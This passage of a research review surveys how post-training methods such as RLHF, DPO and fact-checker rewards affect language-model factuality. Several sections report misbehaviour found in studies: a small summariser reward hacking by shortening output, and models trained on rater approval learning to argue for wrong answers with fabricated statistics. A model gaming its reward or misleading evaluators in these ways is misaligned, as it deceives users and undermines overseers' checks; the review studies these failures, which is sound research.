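The classifier accepted far more summaries than the raters, who rejected a summary for any slight deviation from the article. But the improvement at $\alpha=0.1$ was similar by both measures, 31 percentage points with the classifier and 29 with the raters, which is good evidence that the model did more than exploit the classifier's mistakes. The two reinforcement-learning models also used different sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, so $\alpha$ doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

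At $\alpha=0.1$, summaries became 18% shorter and drew more of their words from the article, though they still rarely copied long stretches. Roit and colleagues interpret the greater overlap as a sign of fewer invented details. They also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training at $\alpha=0.2$. In 27, the model had omitted a detail. For example, a sentence about two people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death no longer gave the reason for the arrest. In 13, the model used a broader description, such as replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

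The raters found the shorter summaries more salient as well as more concise, perhaps because many of the missing details had been wrong or unimportant. But the result depended on the size of the model. With the same settings, a summariser of 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, a clear case of reward hacking. The average length of summaries from the versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective against them.

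Errors that the classifier missed also remained in the summaries. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected at $\alpha=0.1$, 28 added a small detail, such as a name, number or job title, that was not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of on the article.

### Combining several imperfect metrics

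Later work in summarisation tried to make the training signal less dependent on one fallible checker. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used two metrics that take little compute. One measures how similar in meaning each summary sentence is to its closest match in the source, and the other combines entailment scores between pairs of sentences. Because their scores are on different scales, the researchers used each metric only to decide which of two summaries was better. They discarded the 27% to 37% of summary pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained on the rest with DPO.

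The two summaries in each pair were deliberately similar. In one version, they were the two most probable outputs the model found for the same article. Such summaries often differ by only a few words, so the comparison is more likely to reflect a factual difference than one in style or length.

The researchers measured consistency with AlignScore, a stronger entailment-based metric that they had not used in training. They also had GPT-4o mini compare the new summaries with the starting models' summaries for overall quality. The table covers XSum and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries.

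| Starting model | AlignScore, XSum | Win rate, XSum | AlignScore, TL;DR | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (406 million parameters) | 61.9 → 86.6 | 51.4% | 84.9 → 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 → 75.8 | 44.2% | 89.6 → 93.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 42.0% | 91.4 → 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 39.0% | 89.1 → 90.9 | 40.8% |

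Consistency improved in all eight cases, but the judge preferred the starting model in seven. The distilled DeepSeek model had the worst trade-off on XSum, where it gained 0.7 points of AlignScore but lost 61% of comparisons. According to the judge's stated reasons, the preferred summaries had more detail, although it had been told to choose the summary that better covered the main points without unimportant details. No human raters checked either result, and AlignScore is in the same family as one of the two metrics used in training.

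Discarding disagreements helped less consistently than combining the metrics. It raised AlignScore in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing method that Ye and colleagues report, and lowered it in the other five. They had also tried using the metric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, but the summariser often lost its existing abilities unless both it and the metric's underlying model were large. The small model in Roit and colleagues' experiments was similarly unstable.

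### Rewarding answers with quoted evidence

Open questions come without a source article, so OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) found its own sources. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to search, follow links and save passages as references before writing an answer. It learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations, mostly on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

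People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They judged whether a trustworthy reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without having to research it themselves. Their instructions put avoiding unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. But the reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, learned only from the final overall choice, so factual support was just one influence on its score.

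Reinforcement learning against that score helped less than using the score to choose among finished answers. People preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers to the demonstration-trained model's in 58% of comparisons. When the demonstration-trained model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the demonstration-trained model in 68% of comparisons. This was the best WebGPT model, and it used no reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' in 56% of comparisons. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

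Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's training gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that will convince the people rating its answers. WebGPT also tended to accept assumptions built into a question, and it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. One TruthfulQA question was whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and WebGPT's answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Citations could make such mistakes more harmful, because they make an answer look authoritative and may lead users to rely on it too much.

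GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system from DeepMind, gave raters a shorter text to check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to follow each answer with one quotation from a page returned by Google Search. A constraint on the output kept the quotation word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and these choices trained the reward model.

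On 115 factual questions, the share of answers that were both plausible and supported rose from 50.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 60.9% after reinforcement learning. On 121 questions that called for explanations, it rose from 36.4% to 46.3%. As with WebGPT, choosing among several answers had a larger effect. When the reward model chose among 64 answers to each factual question, the supervised model reached 80.0% and the reinforcement-trained model 74.8%. With so few questions, that difference is within the margin of error, but Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which left the reward model less to choose from.

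GopherCite could also abstain, although it had not been trained to. If the best answer's reward score fell below a fixed threshold, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the factual questions, over 90% of those attempts were plausible and supported, compared with 80% when it attempted all of them. On the explanatory questions, the share rose from 67% to over 80%.

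The refusals also replace some good answers. Out of 100 factual questions, the full system gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With the threshold, it gives roughly 63 good answers, 7 bad ones and 30 refusals. It therefore avoids about 13 bad answers but withholds about 17 good ones.

A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of answers from a supervised version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, was truthful on 31.0%, partly because it more often gave uninformative answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Answering with quotations encouraged such mistakes because web pages rarely state that energy drinks don't make people grow wings, so there may be nothing to quote in support of a correct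 answer.

Menick and colleagues also note that the source may be wrong, or that the quotation may come from a study that others failed to replicate. They add that some true claims can't be proved by a short quotation, such as the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) later trained models to quote more from their own pre-training data, especially Wikipedia, and reported that they became more truthful than the original models. A match with Wikipedia shows where the words came from but doesn't guarantee that they answer the question correctly.

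### InstructGPT and general human preferences

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback on the full range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3, and did not require it to cite evidence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs and optimised the fine-tuned model against it with PPO. They prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked the people evaluating the final models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

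On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain nothing that is absent from the input, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures measure faithfulness to the input, not accuracy when the model answers from memory. InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning reduced the rate. Later evidence suggests that preference training can sometimes increase falsehoods.

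The TruthfulQA result also compares GPT-3 with models that had completed both stages. Ouyang and colleagues say in their summary that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but their detailed results call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the reinforcement-trained models tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often confidently stated something false.

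### A separate reward for factual errors

A general preference score does not identify which part of an answer was wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used three reward models instead. People marked errors in answers to ambiguous questions, with the relevant Wikipedia passages supplied. The researchers used these marks to train one model to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, another to detect sentences with incorrect or unverifiable facts, and a third to judge whether the whole answer was complete. The factuality model gave +1 to each sentence without a detected error and −1 to each sentence with one. The researchers then trained the language model with PPO on a weighted sum of the three rewards, minus a KL penalty.

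Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers by overall quality, and produced more reliable reward models. The completeness model agreed with human comparisons 70.9% of the time, while a conventional preference model agreed with overall human choices only 57.2% of the time. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

Both kinds of reward reduced factual errors, but the three separate rewards reduced them more. The factuality model detected no error in 74.9% of sentences from the starting model, 78.1% after ordinary preference training and 81.6% after training with the three rewards. Human raters also found fewer factual errors with the three rewards than with ordinary preference training. Their overall preference was much less clear. They preferred the three-reward model in 30.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model in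 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

Separate rewards also made it possible to see how the goals conflict. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sentence parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

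These scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they may overstate the changes. However, 24 of the 30 examples that the researchers read themselves followed the pattern. When they removed the relevance reward, answers grew to 179 tokens on average because the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

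In this experiment the longer answers were more factual, the reverse of what happened with Roit and colleagues' summaries. This is probably because the model could copy true sentences, even irrelevant ones, from the reliable text it was given, with little risk of error. A model answering from memory risks an error with every detail it adds.

Wu and colleagues asked whether a language model such as GPT-4 could replace people in giving detailed feedback. Later in 2023, Tian and colleagues used automatic fact-checkers instead of human judges to rank a model's answers for factuality training.

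## Why can ordinary post-training make a model less factual?

Post-training usually aims to make a model follow instructions, satisfy its users or solve mathematical problems, and each aim can conflict with accuracy. Researchers have proposed four causes of the loss in accuracy: fine-tuning uses facts the model doesn't know, judges prefer long answers, judges accept persuasive errors, and reinforcement learning rewards only mathematics and code. Controlled experiments support the first cause much better than the other three.

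### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts that the model did not learn during pre-training. Fine-tuning then trains the model to state facts it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this damages the model's existing knowledge.

They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pre-trained, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. For each question they collected 170 answers from the model, varying the worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which happened for 36% of questions. They sorted the remaining facts by how often the model's most probable answer was correct, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets from each category.

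| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on reliably known facts, early stopping → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Most probable answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Only random samples sometimes correct | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

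Early stopping ends training when accuracy on separate questions peaks, which here happened after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from a mixed set barely changed its accuracy. Accuracy fell later, as the model memorised the unknown examples. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it failed on almost half of the test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

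Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula, fitted to results from sets that mixed known and unknown facts:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts cover only the examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Accuracy did fall by that much, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at the end of training. A smaller effect appeared on types of question absent from the training set. For example, learning unknown facts about locations could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general behaviour of answering questions it doesn't know the answer to.

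They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, and longer training did not reduce this figure. But it attempted only 58.7% of questions at early stopping, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers.

The experiment covered one model and very short answers. FLAME reported the same effect of unfamiliar text in a pilot study with longer answers, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

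### Competing explanations for the damage

A fact can be a poor fine-tuning example even if the model saw it during pre-training. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared two training sets of questions about countries, sports and occupations. The answers in both sets were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but the questions in one set were about well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and those in the other were about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. On test questions with different answers, the model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The model without fine-tuning scored 20.1%, so the obscure examples still helped overall, though less than the well-known ones.

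On history questions, however, adding less familiar examples lowered accuracy. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the examples and 58.8% after training on all of them.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. A model can answer a question about Wallock's occupation by recalling facts about him or by naming a common occupation. If it has stored little about him, naming a common occupation works better during training, so training strengthens that approach. They proved that in a simplified one-layer model, such examples shift attention, which determines how much each input word affects the output, away from the subject's name and towards the words that identify the type of question. This shift applies to every subject of that question type. The model still stores the facts about other people but uses them less. The Llama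 model's attention to names also fell after training on obscure subjects.

Kaplan and colleagues instead blame interference between similar facts. They taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Both sets taught the model to assert equally unfamiliar facts, so a general habit of asserting things cannot easily explain the difference. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 places, making the names gradually less realistic reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, then 2.1.

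Their results also suggest that a shift in attention isn't the main cause. When they updated only the attention layers, accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%, although the model learned almost no new facts. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, the other main component of the network, accuracy fell to 78%, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. But the interference account is also incomplete, because the invented-place experiments covered only one type of question and so don't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread to unrelated types.

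Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and penalised later changes in its output probabilities relative to that copy. This form of KL penalty cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes in the weights themselves was much less effective.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a more realistic set of 15,000 instructions left accuracy 7.4 points below the highest reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below the starting model. Self-distillation left it 3.1 points above the starting model. The large losses in the controlled experiments therefore overstate the loss that ordinary instruction tuning is likely to cause.

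### How a model guesses when it does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied which wrong answer a model gives. They argue that a model cannot easily learn each unfamiliar example separately, so it learns a single "blind guess" that gives the lowest total loss across all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}L(P,s_i)$$

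$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $L$ is the training loss, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$. The guess $P_{\text{unf}}$ is a probability distribution over answers, and it does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, it matches how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of answers that its training set had for unfamiliar questions, whatever the right answer was.

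In an experiment with short trivia questions, researchers labelled the training examples that were unfamiliar to the model "I don't know", and the model learned to give that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. It did not learn to do this when they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random examples.

Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. The reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, models guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random choice among four answers scores −1.75 on average. They abstained instead when abstaining scored 0, in which case guessing has a higher expected reward only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right.

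A reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers can also reflect its training data rather than whether the answers are correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it later gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were right or wrong, and when all of them were incorrect, it gave low scores. Kang and colleagues argue that overly high scores do more harm during reinforcement learning than overly low ones, because they encourage the language model to add invented facts.

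A reward model can learn this excessive trust from a stronger model's answers, which contain true statements that the reward model cannot recognise as true. Kang and colleagues therefore built a conservative reward model using answers from the same pre-trained model that the reward model starts from. Because the two share the same knowledge, the answering model usually got wrong any claims unfamiliar to the reward model, so those claims mostly have low scores.

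To build the reward model, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, then scored its answers with FActScore, giving +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. They trained the reward model to predict these scores so that they didn't have to run FActScore during reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts.

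The standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores of answers about unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false facts than supervised fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. It also produced fewer false facts than reinforcement learning with the standard reward model, and about the same number of true ones. The model trained with the conservative reward model gave vaguer answers as subjects became less familiar. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, it said only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine, while the supervised model named characters and actors. FActScore supplied both the training scores and the final evaluation, so these results depend on its accuracy.

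### Judges' preference for long answers

A preference for detail can reward a model for adding claims it is less likely to get right. On LongFact, Chen and colleagues found that QwQ-32B averaged 42.8 supported claims per answer at 56.7% precision, while Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 33.8 at 73.6%. These averages imply about 33 unsupported claims per answer for QwQ and 12 for Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers in 69.4% of comparisons.

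A judge can prefer the less factual response even when it isn't more detailed. Chen and colleagues also compared biographies by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and by DeepSeek-V3. Each model made about 60 claims per biography, but an average of 19 of R1's claims were supported, compared with 24 of V3's. The judge still preferred R1's biographies in 60.3% of comparisons, perhaps because of their style or organisation.

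*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that human evaluators approve flawed answers that are verbose, assertive or flattering. It also cites an experiment in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer but lower-quality answers.

Most of this evidence is about which answers judges choose and does not isolate how training on those choices affects accuracy. In one online training experiment, using a model judge to provide the reward raised the share of false claims. But in experiments by Wu and colleagues, ordinary preference training slightly reduced factual errors in answers based on supplied passages.

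### Judges' acceptance of persuasive errors

If judges can't tell whether an answer is right, training a model on their approval may teach it to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this on questions about long stories and programming problems. In the story task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using either a reward model specific to the task or one based on general user preferences. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people check code.

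Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and could read the story or run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
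| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. For a fair comparison, the last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

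Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training, but other researchers found serious problems in the released code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, and the code cut them to 482 during training, which made most questions impossible to answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. The model could do little except guess and write a plausible defence, and the reward models had no way to penalise invented quotations. When these researchers reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

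They then corrected the experiment with the general reward by supplying the full stories to both models, switching to a language model that could read them, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70% as the reward increased, so the effect disappeared. When they put the missing-text problem back into the new setup, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result must therefore also have depended on the older model or the answer format.

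Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long text. Their paper had not described either choice. The re-examination did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. The fault was less severe in the programming task, where the training code cut off about 30% of problem descriptions.

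Wen and colleagues' control experiment is consistent with the correction. When they rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. Together, these results suggest that a reward given without access to the evidence can produce persuasive errors, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens when the reward model can see the evidence.

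### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and their developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason this way. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that require long answers.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
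|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

QwQ made more supported claims but with lower precision, so it may have traded accuracy for detail. R1 was worse on both measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that its training neglected factuality in favour of mathematics and code, but the models in each pair differ in more than that training stage.

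Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found a similar gap on three short-answer benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, judges rated 53.0% of V3's answers truthful, compared with 45.2% of R1's. The gap was much larger for smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 36.7%, while the version trained to imitate R1 scored 6.9%. However, these smaller models are weak evidence about reinforcement learning because they learned from R1's text through supervised fine-tuning.

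Some of the low scores may not reflect factual errors. On the HaluEval-QA benchmark, the model only has to choose between two answers, so random choice would score about 50%. The R1-imitating Qwen model scored 11.6%, which suggests that many of its outputs were incomplete or in the wrong format. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, so the pattern was not universal even in this study.

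Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the gradient, which determines how training changes the model, is zero after every wrong answer. Its variance is approximately

$$p(1-p)\,\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right\rVert^2$$

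where $y^*$ is a correct answer. Li and Ng state that this variance is extremely high when $p$ is small, but the factor $p(1-p)$ actually shrinks, from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.01$. What grows is the noise relative to the average gradient. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$. On hard questions, the model therefore gets no signal most of the time and an occasional large one.

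They also argue that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and that this randomness produces more false statements. The model can become certain of a wrong answer, too. It then never samples a correct one, so it gets no signal to change. These arguments explain why learning can be slow or get stuck, but they don't show that a model will lose facts it already knew, since a zero gradient leaves the model unchanged.

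A simpler explanation is that R1 makes false steps in its reasoning. Li and Ng manually checked 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and attributed most of R1's errors to such steps. Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to correct false steps when the answer happens to be right.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng's alternative, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks every sentence of the reasoning against supplied Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

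GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but FSPO then adjusts it sentence by sentence. In an answer with an advantage of +0.8, a contradicted sentence receives −0.8, so training makes that sentence less likely, while a supported sentence in an answer with an advantage of −0.8 receives +0.8.

The FSPO experiments trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 2,000 factual questions with passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. For the pre-trained Qwen 2.5 7B, this training raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4% and accuracy on MATH-500 from 35.7% to 75.5%. Much of this gain could come from ordinary training on questions and mathematics, so the better comparison is with GRPO trained on the same data with a reward for the final answer only. FSPO scored higher than this baseline on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, with responses of similar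 length. But it needs a passage that settles each question, which most open-ended requests don't come with.

### Do newer reasoning models still show the gap?

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. These models were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something exists, but did worse on the other types of prompt. However, the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

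*HalluWorld* (2026), which uses questions about simulated grid worlds, found that turning reasoning on made almost no difference to hallucination rates in newer commercial models. GPT-5.5's rate was 4.8% with reasoning off and between 4.8% and 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to between 7.7% and 8.1%, with most of the increase on questions about causes. These tasks don't test knowledge of the real world. Comparing the two modes also measures the effect of the reasoning itself, so it can't reveal damage that training did to the model in both modes.

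Reasoning can also change the type of error. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with requests for computer science articles that met strict conditions. Without reasoning, the models broke the conditions in 66% to 75% of cases but kept their facts accurate. With reasoning, they broke the conditions in only 13% to 26% of cases, but more often altered the details of real articles to fit or invented articles entirely.

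The training recipe may matter more than reasoning itself. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it, but describes the question as still under debate. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison establishing that a specific change improved reasoning while reducing factual reliability.

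*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of each stage, because it followed successive versions of one model. The original model fabricated 34.7% of the claims in its reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it almost unchanged, at 22.6%. When the reward also included a check of the claims in the reasoning, the share fell to 4.3%.

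## What did training on automatically ranked pairs of answers achieve?

From 2023, researchers trained models offline on answers that an automatic system had scored. Factual precision rose in most published experiments. The method worked best when a model learned from its own answers, ranked using an outside source. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, precision rose less and sometimes fell. Some methods also made answers much longer or much shorter.

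### FactTune: ranking answers with a fact-checker

FactTune, the method of Tian and colleagues, needs only a list of prompts and a way to score answers. The researchers used prompts about 463 well-known people and 295 common medical conditions, and kept some of each for testing. For each training prompt, a model wrote several answers (ten per biography and six per medical question). The main version scored each answer with FActScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a small Llama model to check them. Every pair of answers to the same prompt with different scores became a training example, with the higher-scoring answer marked as better. The 288 training biographies, with 45 pairs each, yielded up to 12,960 examples. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on all the answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

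The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with factual precision in brackets. Medical claims count as correct only if they are relevant to the question. The starting models were fine-tuned on all the answers. The "confidence" rows use a ranking method that works without Wikipedia.

| Model | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, starting model | 13.5 / 6.5 (69.6%) | 10.0 / 6.9 (60.0%) |
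| Ranked by FActScore | 14.5 / 3.7 (81.2%) | 12.6 / 4.2 (74.6%) |
| Ranked by confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 (81.9%) | 11.5 / 5.6 (66.8%) |
| Llama 2 7B, starting model | 13.5 / 6.5 (68.7%) | 10.7 / 6.2 (62.7%) |
| Ranked by FActScore | 19.3 / 2.8 (88.0%) | 13.3 / 3.0 (80.9%) |
| Ranked by confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 (78.3%) | 12.9 / 5.3 (70.6%) |

Training on FActScore rankings reduced errors and increased correct claims in all four cases, so the models did not gain precision by saying less. These are among the best results of any offline method, but the starting models were weak. When Tian and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, precision rose by only about five points on each task. In its biographies, the average number of incorrect claims fell from 6.3 to 4.4, and the average number of correct claims fell from 21.4 to 20.0.

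In the ICLR 2024 conference version of the paper, the headline figures are that FactTune's error rate was 53% lower than Llama 2 Chat's for biographies and 50% lower for medical answers. The biography figure doesn't match the paper's results table, where the error rates are 22.6% for Llama 2 Chat and 12.0% for FactTune, a reduction of 47%. The first preprint by Tian and colleagues, which used about half as many test subjects, gave reductions of 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers.

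FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the final ones, so the model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To test this, the researchers hired people online to check 25 answers from each model against Wikipedia. These checkers found that the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about as much as FActScore indicated on the same sample. The accuracy of medical answers rose by 18 points according to them and by 27 according to FActScore. Accuracy therefore did improve, though FActScore may have overstated the gain for medical answers.

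The training also changed the models' style. In the preprint, GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained model as less conversational than the starting model on 31 of 40 questions for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2. Sentences became simpler, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. In the ICLR version, GPT-4 judged the FActScore-trained model more fluent than the starting model in only 33 of 100 comparisons. One sample biography, of the film-maker Greta Gerwig, names the films *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* in two separate sentences. It also wrongly lists an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, a film she directed.

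### Ranking answers by the model's own confidence

Wikipedia doesn't cover every subject, so Tian and colleagues also tried ranking answers without reference text. They assumed that a model's answers tend to be more consistent when they are correct than when they are made up.

GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, for example "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" Llama 1 7B then answered that question 20 times, and a simple program grouped answers that used the same words. If $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the shares of the 20 answers in each group, the two versions of the score are

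$$c_{\max}=\max_i p_i,\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i^2$$

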